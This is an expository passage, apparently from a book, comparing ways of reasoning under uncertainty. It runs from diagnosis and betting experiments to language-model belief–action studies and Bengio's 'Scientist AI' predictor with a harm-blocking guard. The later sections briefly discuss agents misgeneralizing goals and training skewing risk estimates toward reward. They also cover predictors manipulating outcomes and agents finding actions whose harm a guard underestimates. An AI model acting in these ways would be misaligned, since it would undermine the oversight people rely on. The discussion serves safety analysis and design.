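Heckerman drew 26 cases at random from those that other hospitals had referred to the expert, each with a different diagnosis. A trainee pathologist examined the slides and listed the features. The expert saw only this list and gave his own probabilities for the diseases. He then saw the three programs' answers in random order, rated each from 0 to 10, and gave his probabilities again. The second set served as the main standard. The first was a check on whether the programs had swayed him, and they had not done so significantly. Heckerman dropped two cases in which the expert found the list confusing and two of the formulas gave every disease a probability of zero.

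Ratings don't show whether an error would harm a patient, so Heckerman also measured the harm. For each pair of diseases, he asked the expert to imagine having one and being diagnosed with the other, and to state the risk of immediate, painless death he would accept to escape that situation. The risk was measured in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The expert valued a micromort at about $10 and would pay $100 to avoid a needless course of antibiotics, so that mistake counted as 10 micromorts. Collecting these judgements took about 20 hours. Heckerman then used the expert's probabilities to compare each program's diagnosis with the best one available.

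| Formula | Expert's average rating | Loss compared with the best diagnosis, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 10,587 |

The last loss amounts to an extra one-in-a-hundred risk of death. The first two formulas gave the same diagnosis as the standard in 17 of the 24 cases, and the third did so in 12.

All three programs picked the disease with the highest score. When Heckerman had simple Bayes pick the diagnosis with the highest expected utility instead, the loss fell only from 831 to 811. The change made little difference because, in 20 of the 24 cases, diseases with the same treatment and outlook accounted for 95 per cent of the probability.

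Odds-likelihood updating got a lower rating because its extra assumption blurs the differences between diseases. Suppose three diseases are equally probable at first, and each of ten findings has a probability of 0.8 under the first, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. Simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 0.95. Odds-likelihood updating compares each disease with the average of the other two. The evidence favours both of the first two diseases in this comparison, so they get probabilities of 0.57 and 0.43 after rescaling. The blurring helped in five cases where the expert preferred the odds-likelihood answer, apparently because simple Bayes had treated related findings as independent and produced overconfident probabilities.

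The third formula failed for reasons largely unrelated to belief functions as Shafer intended them. Under this formula, no finding can count against a disease, so a disease keeps its score even when a finding rules it out. The formula also counts the prior probability again with every finding, so a disease with a prior of 0.10 reaches a belief of 0.65, before rescaling, after ten findings that carry no information. Heckerman called the method "fraught with difficulties" and presented it as a warning about the mistakes novices could make with a confusing literature.

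The same man supplied the probabilities, the standard and the ratings, so the test measured how well each formula reproduced his conclusions from his inputs. Heckerman left the true diagnoses out of the scoring because a good decision can turn out badly. He claimed only that the choice of method can matter in a real system, and the experiment supports that.

### Sixty builders and one imaginary machine

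A formula that works well for its inventors may be hard for other people to use. *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems* (Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues, 2013), a paper from the end of the 1980s, reports a test of this in which 60 volunteers at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas each built a small expert system. The volunteers first learned to tell from temperature and pressure readings whether a fictitious machine was malfunctioning. The chance of a malfunction was 0.1 if both readings were normal, 0.2 if one was high and 0.9 if both were high. Each volunteer trained until they got about 85 per cent of 20 consecutive cases right, which is close to the best possible.

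Each volunteer then used one of six methods, ten people to a method, to write a program that captured what they had learned. They could test and adjust it for as long as they liked. Two of the methods, EMYCIN and the method from PROSPECTOR, used if-then rules. EMYCIN is MYCIN's reasoning system without its medical knowledge, and PROSPECTOR is a program for finding ore. Another method, simplified probability, required the proportion of malfunctions under each of the four combinations of readings. The researchers ran every finished program on 30 new cases.

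| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when one was high and one normal | Correct overall, if 30 per cent of cases are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| PROSPECTOR | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Simplified probability | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Fuzzy sets | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The last column averages the other two, weighted by how often the researchers' probabilities produce mixed readings. On mixed readings, the two rule-based methods did much worse than a program that always answered "working", which would be right 80 per cent of the time. But mixed cases are the minority, and the overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The difference showed up only when the researchers separated the two types of case.

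The volunteers who used rules knew the right answers, since during training they had guessed "malfunction" for mixed readings no more often than the other groups. Their programs went wrong because they set the strengths of their rules too high. On a common scale from 0 to 1, their average estimates for mixed readings ranged from 0.59 to 0.81, while the other groups' ranged from 0.33 to 0.50.

MYCIN's combining formula suggests how this happens. A builder who writes one rule for each of the two readings, and wants them together to give 0.9, must give each rule a strength of 0.68. One high reading then supports a malfunction with 0.68, unless another rule counts the normal reading against it. Vaughan and colleagues concluded that the builders found it hard to see how the numbers in their rules would interact. Simplified probability avoids this difficulty because builders judge each combination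 directly, which is practical only when there are few combinations.

Dempster–Shafer did far better in this study than in Pathfinder. In this version, a normal reading put mass on "working", so evidence could count for or against it. Vaughan and colleagues stressed that, for each of the six methods, at least one volunteer built a very accurate program. They measured how easily people could use the methods on a problem with two clues, not what an experienced builder could achieve.

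### Wrong numbers in a Bayesian network

In 1996, Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues tested how errors in the probabilities of Bayesian networks affect diagnosis, using networks for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They added random noise to the probabilities and also changed how verbal frequencies such as "often" were converted to numbers. Even large amounts of noise reduced diagnostic performance only modestly. Random errors in many findings probably cancel to some extent, but an expert's errors may not, for instance if the expert habitually gives rare events too much weight.

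Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche gave a mathematical limit in 2002. If every variable is yes-or-no, changing one entry of a table cannot shift the log-odds of any answer by more than it shifts the log-odds of the entry:

$$|\Delta \text{ log-odds of the answer}| \leq |\Delta \text{ log-odds of the entry}|$$

An error in an entry near 0 or 1 can therefore do more damage than an error of the same size in the middle of the range. In the pump network, a worn bearing grinds with probability 0.80 and a sound one with probability 0.10, and a grinding pump fails with probability 0.53. If the 0.80 is too high by 0.09, the correct failure probability is 0.52. If the 0.10 is too high by 0.09, it is 0.70, and a service costing 60 units becomes worth buying.

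Diagnosis is probably an easy test, because a program can get the probabilities wrong and still rank the right disease first. An engineer deciding whether to service a machine needs a more accurate failure probability if the expected cost of failure is close to the price of the service.

### Bets on who was logged on

*Evidential Reasoning in a Network Usage Prediction Testbed* (Loui, 2013) describes work in progress from the late 1980s that tested Kyburg's rules on real data. At random times, Loui recorded who was using a network of UNIX computers. A program received 60 of these snapshots and some facts about another one, such as that it was taken at a weekend and that the user "marsh" was logged on. It had to estimate the probability that "jackson" was also logged on. Often no snapshot in the sample matched all the facts, so the program had to combine several partly relevant classes of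 snapshots.

Loui put 40 questions, each with a bet attached, to seven methods and to eight people who used the network, including himself. In one bet, a program could pay 1 for a chance at a pot of 10, offer that bet to someone else, or abstain. Other bets had different stakes and odds. A program that used a probability interval abstained if the price fell inside it.

| Method | Type of answer | Net winnings | Gains as a share of gains plus losses | Abstentions |
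|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule, all classes | Interval | 172.5 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Average, most specific classes | Point | 160 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Kyburg's rules | Interval | 136.5 | 0.84 | 6 |
| Average, all classes | Point | 136.5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Dempster's rule, most specific classes | Interval | 126.5 | 0.90 | 13 |
| Loui's variant of Kyburg's rules | Interval | 123 | 0.86 | 12 |
| Weighting by similarity | Point | 92.5 | 0.68 | 0 |
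| Most successful person | – | 57 | 0.85 | 24 |

All four interval methods beat all three point methods on the share of gains. The order largely reverses on net winnings, and Loui concluded that this score favours point probabilities. More exactly, it favours methods that bet often, since the highest net winnings went to an interval method whose intervals were so narrow that it never abstained.

That method was Dempster's rule applied to overlapping samples as though they were independent, the misuse that made the probability of pump failure fall sharply when a second plant sent its records. It still won the most money. An overconfident program loses no money from its overconfidence as long as its probability is on the correct side of the price. In a run of 40 questions, all the methods also agreed on more than half. Loui therefore ran 750 harder questions, setting each price at the average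 of the methods' answers. The method with the lowest winnings then earned 5 per cent as much as the best, compared with 53 per cent in the first run. Dempster's rule still came first, and Kyburg's rules earned 85 per cent as much.

Loui also explained why abstaining looks bad over many bets. Suppose the interval is [0.40, 0.52] and the price is 0.50. Most of the interval lies below the price, so offering the bet is probably the better side, and a program that does so over many such bets gains. The programs in his test followed a rule for a single bet, so those with intervals abstained and missed this gain.

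Every program won more than every person. People overestimated the chance that "cheng", who ran the backups, was logged on during a backup, because backups went on long after he had left. Loui thought the programs won more because they had the data, whichever rules they used to process it. In another run he lowered the confidence level from 0.9 towards 0.7 as the stakes rose, the opposite of Hill's advice to be more cautious when more is at stake. This earned slightly more than either fixed level, but the run had only 40 questions, and Loui said it needed much more investigation.

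### Why a choosy player beat the Bayesian

A coin with an unknown bias is a simpler test because it doesn't require choosing a reference class. In *Choosing Among Interpretations of Probability* (2013, first presented in 1999), Kyburg and Teng had two programs bet on such coins. Before each toss, they posted a random price between 0 and 1 for a ticket that paid 1 on heads, and each program could buy a ticket, sell one or decline. The Bayesian program started with a flat prior and compared its probability of heads with the price. The interval program used a 90 per cent confidence interval and declined if the price fell inside it.

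A rule that let everyone bet on every toss would have favoured the Bayesian, which always has an opinion. Kyburg and Teng therefore limited how many bets each player could place. They had the Bayesian save its bets for the last tosses, when it knew the most, and let the interval player bet whenever the price was outside its interval. These are the average profits per allowed bet, over coins with chances of heads of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9:

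| Tosses | Bets allowed | Bayesian | Interval player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | half the tosses | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 10 | half the tosses | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| 20 | half the tosses | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| 50 | half the tosses | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 14 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

A little arithmetic explains the Bayesian's score. A player who knows that the chance of heads is *p*, and who must bet at a random price *t*, gains the distance between the two on average. Over all prices this comes to

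$$\int_0^1 |p - t|\,dt = \frac{p^2 + (1-p)^2}{2}$$

which is 0.41 for the most biased coins, 0.25 for the fair one and 0.33 on average over the five. The Bayesian's 0.33 in the 50-toss game is thus as much as anyone could expect who bets on 25 tosses in a row, even someone who has been told the coin's bias. It had nothing more to learn that would raise its profit.

The interval player earned more because it skipped the poor prices. A price just below the chance of heads offers almost no gain, so betting on it wastes one of a limited number of bets. A player who knew the bias and bet only on the half of prices farthest from it would average about 0.52. The interval player reached 0.44 by using its interval to decide which prices to skip. When all 20 tosses were open to bets, it had no reason to save bets, so each refusal gave up a small expected gain and it fell behind. In the three-toss game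 it hardly bet at all, because an exact 90 per cent interval still runs from 0.22 to 1 after two heads in two tosses.

Kyburg and Teng took the results to suggest that accepting statistical hypotheses is more than a rough approximation of Bayesian updating. That seems too strong, because a Bayesian can decline prices close to its own estimate when bets are scarce, and the Bayesian they tested had no rule for doing so. Kyburg and Teng acknowledged that part of the difference could come from the set-up and called for a test with a more refined Bayesian strategy.

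The players' settings also affected their earnings. With 20 tosses and 10 bets, the interval player earned 0.41 at confidence levels from 50 to 80 per cent but only 0.32 at 99 per cent, about the same as the Bayesian. A Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to ten extra heads earned 0.26 instead of 0.32.

### Ten players and a million games

Later simulations removed the limit on bets. *A Battle in the Statistics Wars* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2021) simulated bets on a coin by a Bayesian, a player using confidence intervals, a player based on Williamson's theory and a player using only the observed frequency. Unlike Kyburg and Teng, the study found no systematic difference between the Bayesian and the interval player, provided that the Bayesian had a flat prior and the interval player used a low confidence level. Biased priors did surprising harm to the Bayesian, and high confidence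 levels hurt the interval player and the Williamson player.

In 2023 Radzvilas and colleagues added Kyburg's system, with a range of decision rules, to the comparison. In each game a player watched four tosses of a coin, saw a random price, and then bet on heads or tails for the fifth toss or abstained. Each test lasted 1,000 games, and players kept their records from one game to the next. The researchers ran 1,000 tests for each setting, using coins with the same five biases as before, and gave every player the same tosses and prices.

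Their main score compares how often a player bets on heads and on tails with how often someone who knew the coin's probability of heads would. If a coin lands heads 30 per cent of the time and prices are random, that person bets on heads whenever the price is below 0.30, which is in 30 per cent of games. A player whose shares of bets match that person's scores 100, and abstaining loses points. The table gives average scores after 250 games. Its second column follows from the definitions of the rules and agrees with the published counts of abstentions.

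| Player | What it does when the price is inside its interval | Score at 99 per cent confidence | Score at 50 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, flat prior | Has no interval | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Hurwicz rule, weight of 0.25 or 0.5 on the worse end | Bets according to the midpoint | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Minimax regret | Abstains in the middle third | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Interval dominance | Picks heads, tails or abstaining at random | 96.9 | 99.1 |
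| Hurwicz rule, weight of 0.75 | Abstains in the middle half | 95.2 | 98.6 |
| Maximin | Always abstains | 90.3 | 97.1 |

The two Hurwicz players that matched the Bayesian behave like players with point probabilities. They use the midpoint of the interval, which at 50 per cent confidence is close to the estimate from a flat prior. For 10 failures among 50 pumps, the two estimates differ by less than 0.01. The result shows that Kyburg's method of deriving probabilities from records does as well as the Bayesian method in this game, but it gives less support to the view that intervals help in making choices.

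According to the paper, Levi's E-admissibility did as well as these two and made exactly the same bets. But when the price is inside the interval, some probabilities in it favour heads and others favour tails, so Levi's rule permits both bets. By the paper's procedure for such cases, the player should then have chosen at random, yet the published counts show that it never did. The program seems to have followed a stricter rule than Levi's. A player that followed Levi's rule as stated would have behaved like the one with interval dominance and scored about 97 at the higher confidence level.

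Maximin's low score is also hard to interpret because abstaining lowers the score twice. Abstaining incurs a penalty, and it also reduces the shares of bets on heads and tails, which the score compares with the ideal. With a fair coin and 99 per cent confidence, maximin abstained in 14 per cent of its first 250 games and scored 86.

The loss is smaller when measured in money. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, half of them heads, the 99 per cent interval runs from about 0.37 to 0.63. Maximin then declines about a quarter of the prices, but these offer the least to gain, so it gives up only about 7 per cent of the available profit. At 50 per cent confidence it gives up less than 1 per cent. In graphs of average profit, maximin and interval dominance still came last, while minimax regret did as well as the leading methods.

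The score can also be too high, since it is based on how often a player bets on each side but not on the prices. Someone who bet on heads in a random 30 per cent of games with the 30 per cent coin would get a perfect score but earn 0.08 a game, against 0.29 for someone who knew the coin and looked at the prices. The profit graphs help guard against this.

### Classifiers that answer with several classes

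Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they grade a classifier that may answer "cat or dog". One common score gives 1/*k* of a point to a set of *k* classes that contains the right one. Marco Zaffalon, Giorgio Corani and Denis Mauá objected in 2012 that a random guess from the set would earn the same on average, although a user who dislikes risk would prefer the set. They proposed scores that give 0.65 or 0.80 of a point, instead of 0.5, to a pair that contains the right class.

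The choice of score can determine which classifier ranks higher. A fifth of the pumps with the warning sign fail, so a classifier that always answers "survives" averages 0.80. One that always answers "fails or survives" averages 0.50, 0.65 or 0.80, depending on the score. Under the last score the two classifiers tie, although the second gives no useful information about any pump.

Recent experiments mostly avoid choosing a single score. At a 2025 conference, Kaizheng Wang, Fabio Cuzzolin and colleagues presented a method that builds a credal set from the lowest and highest probability that several neural networks give each class. Compared with averaging the predictions, the sets flagged unfamiliar images better, and a single probability derived from each set was better calibrated on corrupted images. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* instead reported coverage and efficiency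 in its 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, described earlier. These results suggest that credal sets contain usable information about what a model doesn't know. Neither experiment weighted answers by their consequences, so neither measured whether the sets led to better decisions.

### The narrow range of the tasks

The tasks in these experiments are mostly coin tosses and diagnoses, with payoffs known in advance. In the coin games, every toss has the same chance of heads, so old records never become outdated. Radzvilas and colleagues pointed out that intervals and cautious rules are often meant for processes that change or that nobody can estimate, and that their own results don't extend to choices in which no learning is possible. Only Loui's programs had to choose among conflicting reference classes, the problem most of Kyburg's rules address.

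The betting tests also add up many small gains and losses. Maximin protects against the worst expected result of a single choice, and an average over hundreds of bets does not measure that protection. Radzvilas and colleagues suggested that later studies could also record how much payoffs vary and how often a player loses money. None of these experiments raised the stakes partway through a plan.

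In the coin games, the experimenters set the payoff for abstaining at exactly zero. Kyburg and Teng considered charging a small fee for each refusal, and Radzvilas and colleagues noted that a guaranteed reward for abstaining would change how all the players behave, including those that now never abstain. With the pump, by contrast, abstaining has an expected loss of about 20 units.

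## Whether forming beliefs should be kept separate from choosing actions

The programs that bet on coins worked out a probability or an interval and then applied a betting rule to it. A system can be designed this way, with one part that infers and another that chooses, or as a single process that takes in evidence and outputs actions. An influence diagram keeps probabilities and utilities in different nodes, but a neural network that learned to manage pumps by trial and error might have no identifiable part that represents either.

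Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg illustrated the separation with a hungry agent that has some berries. The agent first infers what its records of other berries imply about these, and then decides whether to eat them. They also reported the objection that an agent forced to choose between starvation and food poisoning should eat the berries whatever it infers about them, so a long inference would be wasted. They set this objection aside because their own method requires little computation.

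Suppose the agent loses 100 by starving, 20 by getting food poisoning and nothing by eating a good berry. Its loss from eating is then at most 20, so it should eat whatever interval it infers for the chance that the berry is good. Now suppose the agent is well fed, so that a good berry is worth 10, a bad one −30 and going without 0. Eating is worthwhile only if the chance of a good berry is above 0.75. The interval of [0.35, 0.75] that Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg derive rules this out, while the older cover of [0.30, 0.90] leaves it open, so the more careful inference affects only the well-fed agent's decision.

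A system with separate parts for forming beliefs and choosing actions can handle the starving agent with little computation. Expected value changes linearly with probability, so an action that is best when the probability is 0 and when it is 1 is also best at every probability in between. The system can check those two cases before it looks up any records, and if the same action is best in both, it can skip inference. The stakes then determine whether the system infers anything, but not what it infers.

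### What a separate belief allows

People can check a stated probability without knowing what anyone will do with it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) collected 14 forecasts about a stock from GPT-OSS-120B on each of 100 stock-days, and calculated the profit a trader could lock in by betting against inconsistencies among them. The profit averaged about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked, and was at least 1 per cent on six stock-days. Rounding could explain no more than 0.005 per cent.

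A belief can also serve more than one goal. The engineer can use the same estimate of 0.21 for the pump whether a service costs 15 or 25, and an insurer can use it to set a premium. A system that has learned only "service pumps that show this sign" has learned the right action for one price. If the price rises, it must learn again, even though the pumps have not changed.

The third advantage of separating beliefs from actions is protection against wishful thinking. If a plant rewards a program for keeping pumps running, training may lower its estimates of the chance that they will fail. The danger of an outcome can also distort estimates, as it did when MYCIN's rules gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* infections because they were dangerous.

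Separation also lets a designer improve one part at a time. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a fixed program that turns any language model's forecasts into trades on prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on future events. The program enforces limits on stakes and losses in code rather than in the model's prompt, so they hold even when the model is confidently wrong. Its developers can compare trading rules on identical beliefs by replaying stored forecasts.

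In practice, systems with similar beliefs can make different choices. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models gave similar forecasts for 104 matches but differed sharply in how disciplined their betting was. None beat the bookmaker. In the simulated coding task of *Bellman Language Models*, described earlier, a standard algorithm that used a language model's probabilities made better choices than the model itself.

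### The cost of reasoning

The case against separation starts from the fact that the decision determines how precise a belief needs to be. If servicing the pump costs 15, the best choice is the same whether the probability of failure is 0.21 or 0.24, but if it costs 22, the best choice depends on which probability is right.

A machine with limited resources must also choose what to compute. Suppose the program could analyse a long recording of the pump to find out whether it grinds. In the earlier network, knowing this saves about 7.8 units on average when the service costs 25, so the program should skip the analysis if it would keep the pump idle at a cost of 10. The analysis is worth nothing when the service costs 60, because the program would decline the service even for a grinding pump, which has an expected loss of 53. It is also worth nothing when the service costs 5, because the program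 would buy the service even for a quiet pump, which has an expected loss of about 9. An inference module without access to the price therefore can't determine whether the analysis is worth running.

Deciding what to compute also takes computation. To arrive at 7.8, the program needed rough probabilities for what the analysis would show. If it had to work those out as carefully as the analysis itself, deciding whether to run the analysis would take more computation than running it. At some point it has to follow a fixed rule, such as "stop when the quick estimate is far from the price".

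In Kyburg's system, the stakes determine how probable a statement must be to be accepted, but they don't change its probability. The argument that inference uses limited resources supports a similar arrangement, in which the part that chooses actions also controls which questions the inference part works on and for how long. That argument gives no reason for the stakes to influence the answers.

Even letting preferences determine how many times an analysis is run can distort beliefs. Suppose a manager would prefer not to service the pump, and the program repeats a noisy analysis until one run puts the failure probability below 0.25. If a single run wrongly gives a figure that low one time in five, at least one of five runs will do so about two times in three. A program that reports only that run has a biased belief, even though every run was carried out correctly. A safe design fixes the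 number of runs in advance or averages them all.

### What language models state and what they choose

A language model will state a probability or choose an action when asked, but nothing in its construction guarantees that the two will agree. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for probabilities on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They then gave each model $100 and the market's odds, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs.

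They first made sure that the models could do the arithmetic. If a market prices heads on a fair coin at 0.25, a bettor who wants the highest average winnings should stake all $100 on heads. One who wants to maximize the logarithm of wealth should stake a third of it, because the best fraction is

$$\frac{p - m}{1 - m} = \frac{0.5 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where *p* is the probability and *m* the price. GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every coin bet exactly right. On the real questions, however, no model bet on the side its own probability favoured more than 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against it more than half the time.

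The models may have revised their estimates in response to the market's odds, but that doesn't explain the result. If a model moves its estimate only part of the way toward the market price, the same side is still the better bet. The bet would reverse only if noise tipped a close case or the revised estimate overshot the price.

In another test, models answering trivia questions were told to use a search tool, which always gave the right answer, only when unsure. They used it somewhat more when their stated confidence was low, but for a few models, confidence and search use were almost unrelated. Good calibration did not predict consistent behaviour either. The average correlation between the two across the experiments was 0.17, a rough figure because there were only seven models.

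*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested whether models would decline to answer when mistakes were heavily penalized. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining scores 0, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right is above 0.9. The models kept answering under heavy penalties. A simple rule for abstaining, applied afterwards to their stated confidence, would have scored better. This is direct evidence for a separate decision step, at least for those models.

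### Testing a belief without knowing the goal

If a model's actions don't fit its stated probability, its reasoning may be faulty, or its utilities may differ from those the experimenter assumed. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that need no assumption about the model's utilities.

The first test checks whether a stated probability reflects all the information the model has that affects its choice. Suppose a model gives each of 100 pumps a failure probability of 0.20, recommends servicing 30 of them, and nobody acts on the advice. If 12 of the 30 fail but only 8 of the other 70, the model's choices contained information that its probabilities left out. The second test checks whether choices move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Both tests are needed because a model that acts at random passes the first.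 When a model passes both, its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational agent who really has the stated beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to diagnoses of heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They gave 200 cases for each task to GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. Adding the model's action to its stated probability cut the error in predicting the true condition by an average of 15 per cent for Llama and 5 or 6 per cent for the others. On the second test, choices moved clearly in one direction in nine combinations, the evidence was too weak to tell in six, and choices moved the wrong way in one.

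In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) studied newer models and found closer agreement. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases from kidney disease screening, forecasts of social science experiments, and the party game Werewolf, in which players must work out who is secretly the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then fitted a statistical model in which a single hidden number per case, the degree of belief, accounts for all 16 answers.

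For the strongest models, a belief fitted to some of a model's answers correctly ranked 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases on the model's other answers. A single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

They also posed the same decision in three ways. A model might read that it should act if the probability is above 20 per cent, that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. The cutoff is 20 per cent each time. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was worded as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose cutoffs they show, came close to the correct cutoff in all three versions.

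The results differ from those of Pal and colleagues partly because Smolin and Wilder tested newer models and partly because the two papers define consistency differently. Smolin and Wilder's main analysis lets each question have its own cutoff, so a model that bets only when the odds are better than they need to be can still count as consistent. Against a fixed market price, the same model would often make the wrong bet.

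The belief they measured may also be specific to one run of a model. They had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2 write several separate pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for probabilities after each. About half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If an agent saves one of these probabilities for later use, another run might therefore not reproduce it.

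Agreement between beliefs and choices does not make either of them right. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents searched for a way to forecast stock returns and stated the probability that their forecasting model would beat the historical average over 360 later months. In all 3,990 runs of the commercial agents in the main experiments, the agent gave a positive conclusion exactly when it had stated a probability of at least 0.5. On simulated data, however, the probabilities were much too high:

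| Agent | Average probability stated with a positive conclusion | Share of those models that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

A separate system for choosing actions would have relied on the same inflated estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found a similar fault in models deciding whether to take on tasks where failure was costly. All the models overestimated their chances of success, and several became more overconfident as they worked through a task.

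### Beliefs that no part of the system stores

*Reinforcement learning* trains a system by adjusting it so that its actions earn more reward. A network trained this way from observations straight to actions has no table of probabilities and no list of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, recounts an experiment in which an agent learned to get a coin that always lay at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. If the agent had been built with an explicit goal and an explicit belief about where the coin was, the researchers could have seen the mistake before moving the coin.

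Some information may still be recoverable from inside the network. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained small classifiers to read from the model's internal activity its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves they inferred how much it valued each position. The *belief–action gap* is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action the model took, both calculated from the decoded belief. If a program gave the pump a failure probability of 0.21 and declined a service costing 15, its gap would be 6.

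Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to move at once to 0.27 when it could reason first, so its moves fitted the decoded belief better. But that belief also became vaguer, as the classifiers identified the model's exact cell 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13 per cent after. The inferred values are a weak point because they correctly predicted new moves only 29 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four moves.

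Direct questions about the grid gave clearer evidence. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. In 682 cases where its preferred move changed during reasoning, the correctness of its reports about the grid changed in only 14. Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence to the reasoning that said the model's second choice was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, it switched every time. The added sentence contained no new fact about the grid, so in this model a claim about what to do can change the action without first changing a belief.

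### A predictor with no goal

Bengio and colleagues proposed a strict separation, which they call *Scientist AI*. One component, the *world model*, generates theories that could explain the data, each made of statements about causes. It weights a theory by how well it predicts the data and how briefly it can be stated, with every extra bit of length halving the starting weight. The other component, the *inference machine*, is a neural network that answers questions with probabilities, averaging over the theories:

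$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid X, D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

Suppose two theories explain a pump's warning sign equally well and get equal weight. One gives a 0.4 chance that the pump will burst if it keeps running, and the other gives almost none. Averaging their predictions gives a chance of about 0.2, whereas a system that had settled on the more comforting theory would report nearly 0.

Nobody can sum over all theories, so the network learns to approximate the answer from examples that the world model generates. This suits problems whose rules are simpler than their consequences. The rules of Go fit on a page, for example, but playing well takes a large network. Limited computing also affects which theories the system uses. The equations of quantum physics take too much computation to apply to large molecules, so the system would rely on approximate chemical theories for them. Inference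 in this design is therefore separate from goals, but it still depends on how much computation is available.

The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training gives no reward for what happens after it answers. It treats "someone wrote that the pump is safe" as an observation, and "the pump is safe" as a separate statement whose probability it must estimate. When people want the system to act, other software proposes actions, queries the system for the probability of harm, and blocks any action for which that probability is above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a program that proposes installing a software patch.

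The published follow-up is mostly theory. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify what the training must satisfy, without a finished algorithm for labelling sources. They prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \leq C \times R$$

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, before training favours any of them, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share by. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument that both numbers should be small is that serious harm would need many coordinated errors that training never rewards. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the software that acts on the predictions.

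*AI and World Models* (2026) criticizes the reliance on neural networks, for which no workable theory exists, and concludes that nobody can prove general results about the system. The bound avoids part of this problem because it doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. But someone still has to show that *C* is small for real training, which is a claim about how neural networks learn.

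### When a predictor acts in effect

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts when people act on it. Suppose the engineer services the pump, at a price of 15, whenever the system announces a failure probability above 0.15, and that servicing prevents failure. The probability of failure is then 0 after any announcement above 0.15 and 0.21 after any other, so no announcement is correct. The 2025 paper's remedy is to ask the system what would happen if its answer had no effect, which here means asking how likely the pump is to fail without servicing.

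Some predictions make themselves true, so a system could have several correct answers to choose from. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the surrounding software, which follows written rules. They also forbid rewarding a predictor for its long-run accuracy in the world, because it could become more accurate by making the world more predictable.

The larger difficulty is that anyone can build an agent from a predictor. A short program can repeatedly query the predictor for what someone pursuing a goal would do next, carry out the answer and feed back the result. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and proposes using a second copy of the system as a guard. The combined system is an agent by any ordinary standard, but its goal is written in code that people can read and change, unlike the goal of the agent that ran past the coin.

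Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome also makes the prediction for that action less reliable. Suppose 100 plans each have a 0.5 chance of success, and the predictor's estimates contain independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The plan with the highest estimate will appear to have a chance of about 0.75. The predictor therefore overestimates the chosen plan's chance by about 0.25, even though its estimates are right on average across all the plans. An exact Bayesian calculation would allow for this, but a network that only approximates one may not. The same applies to a guard, since an agent that tries many actions will tend to find the ones whose harm the guard underestimates.

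### Measurements that would decide between the designs

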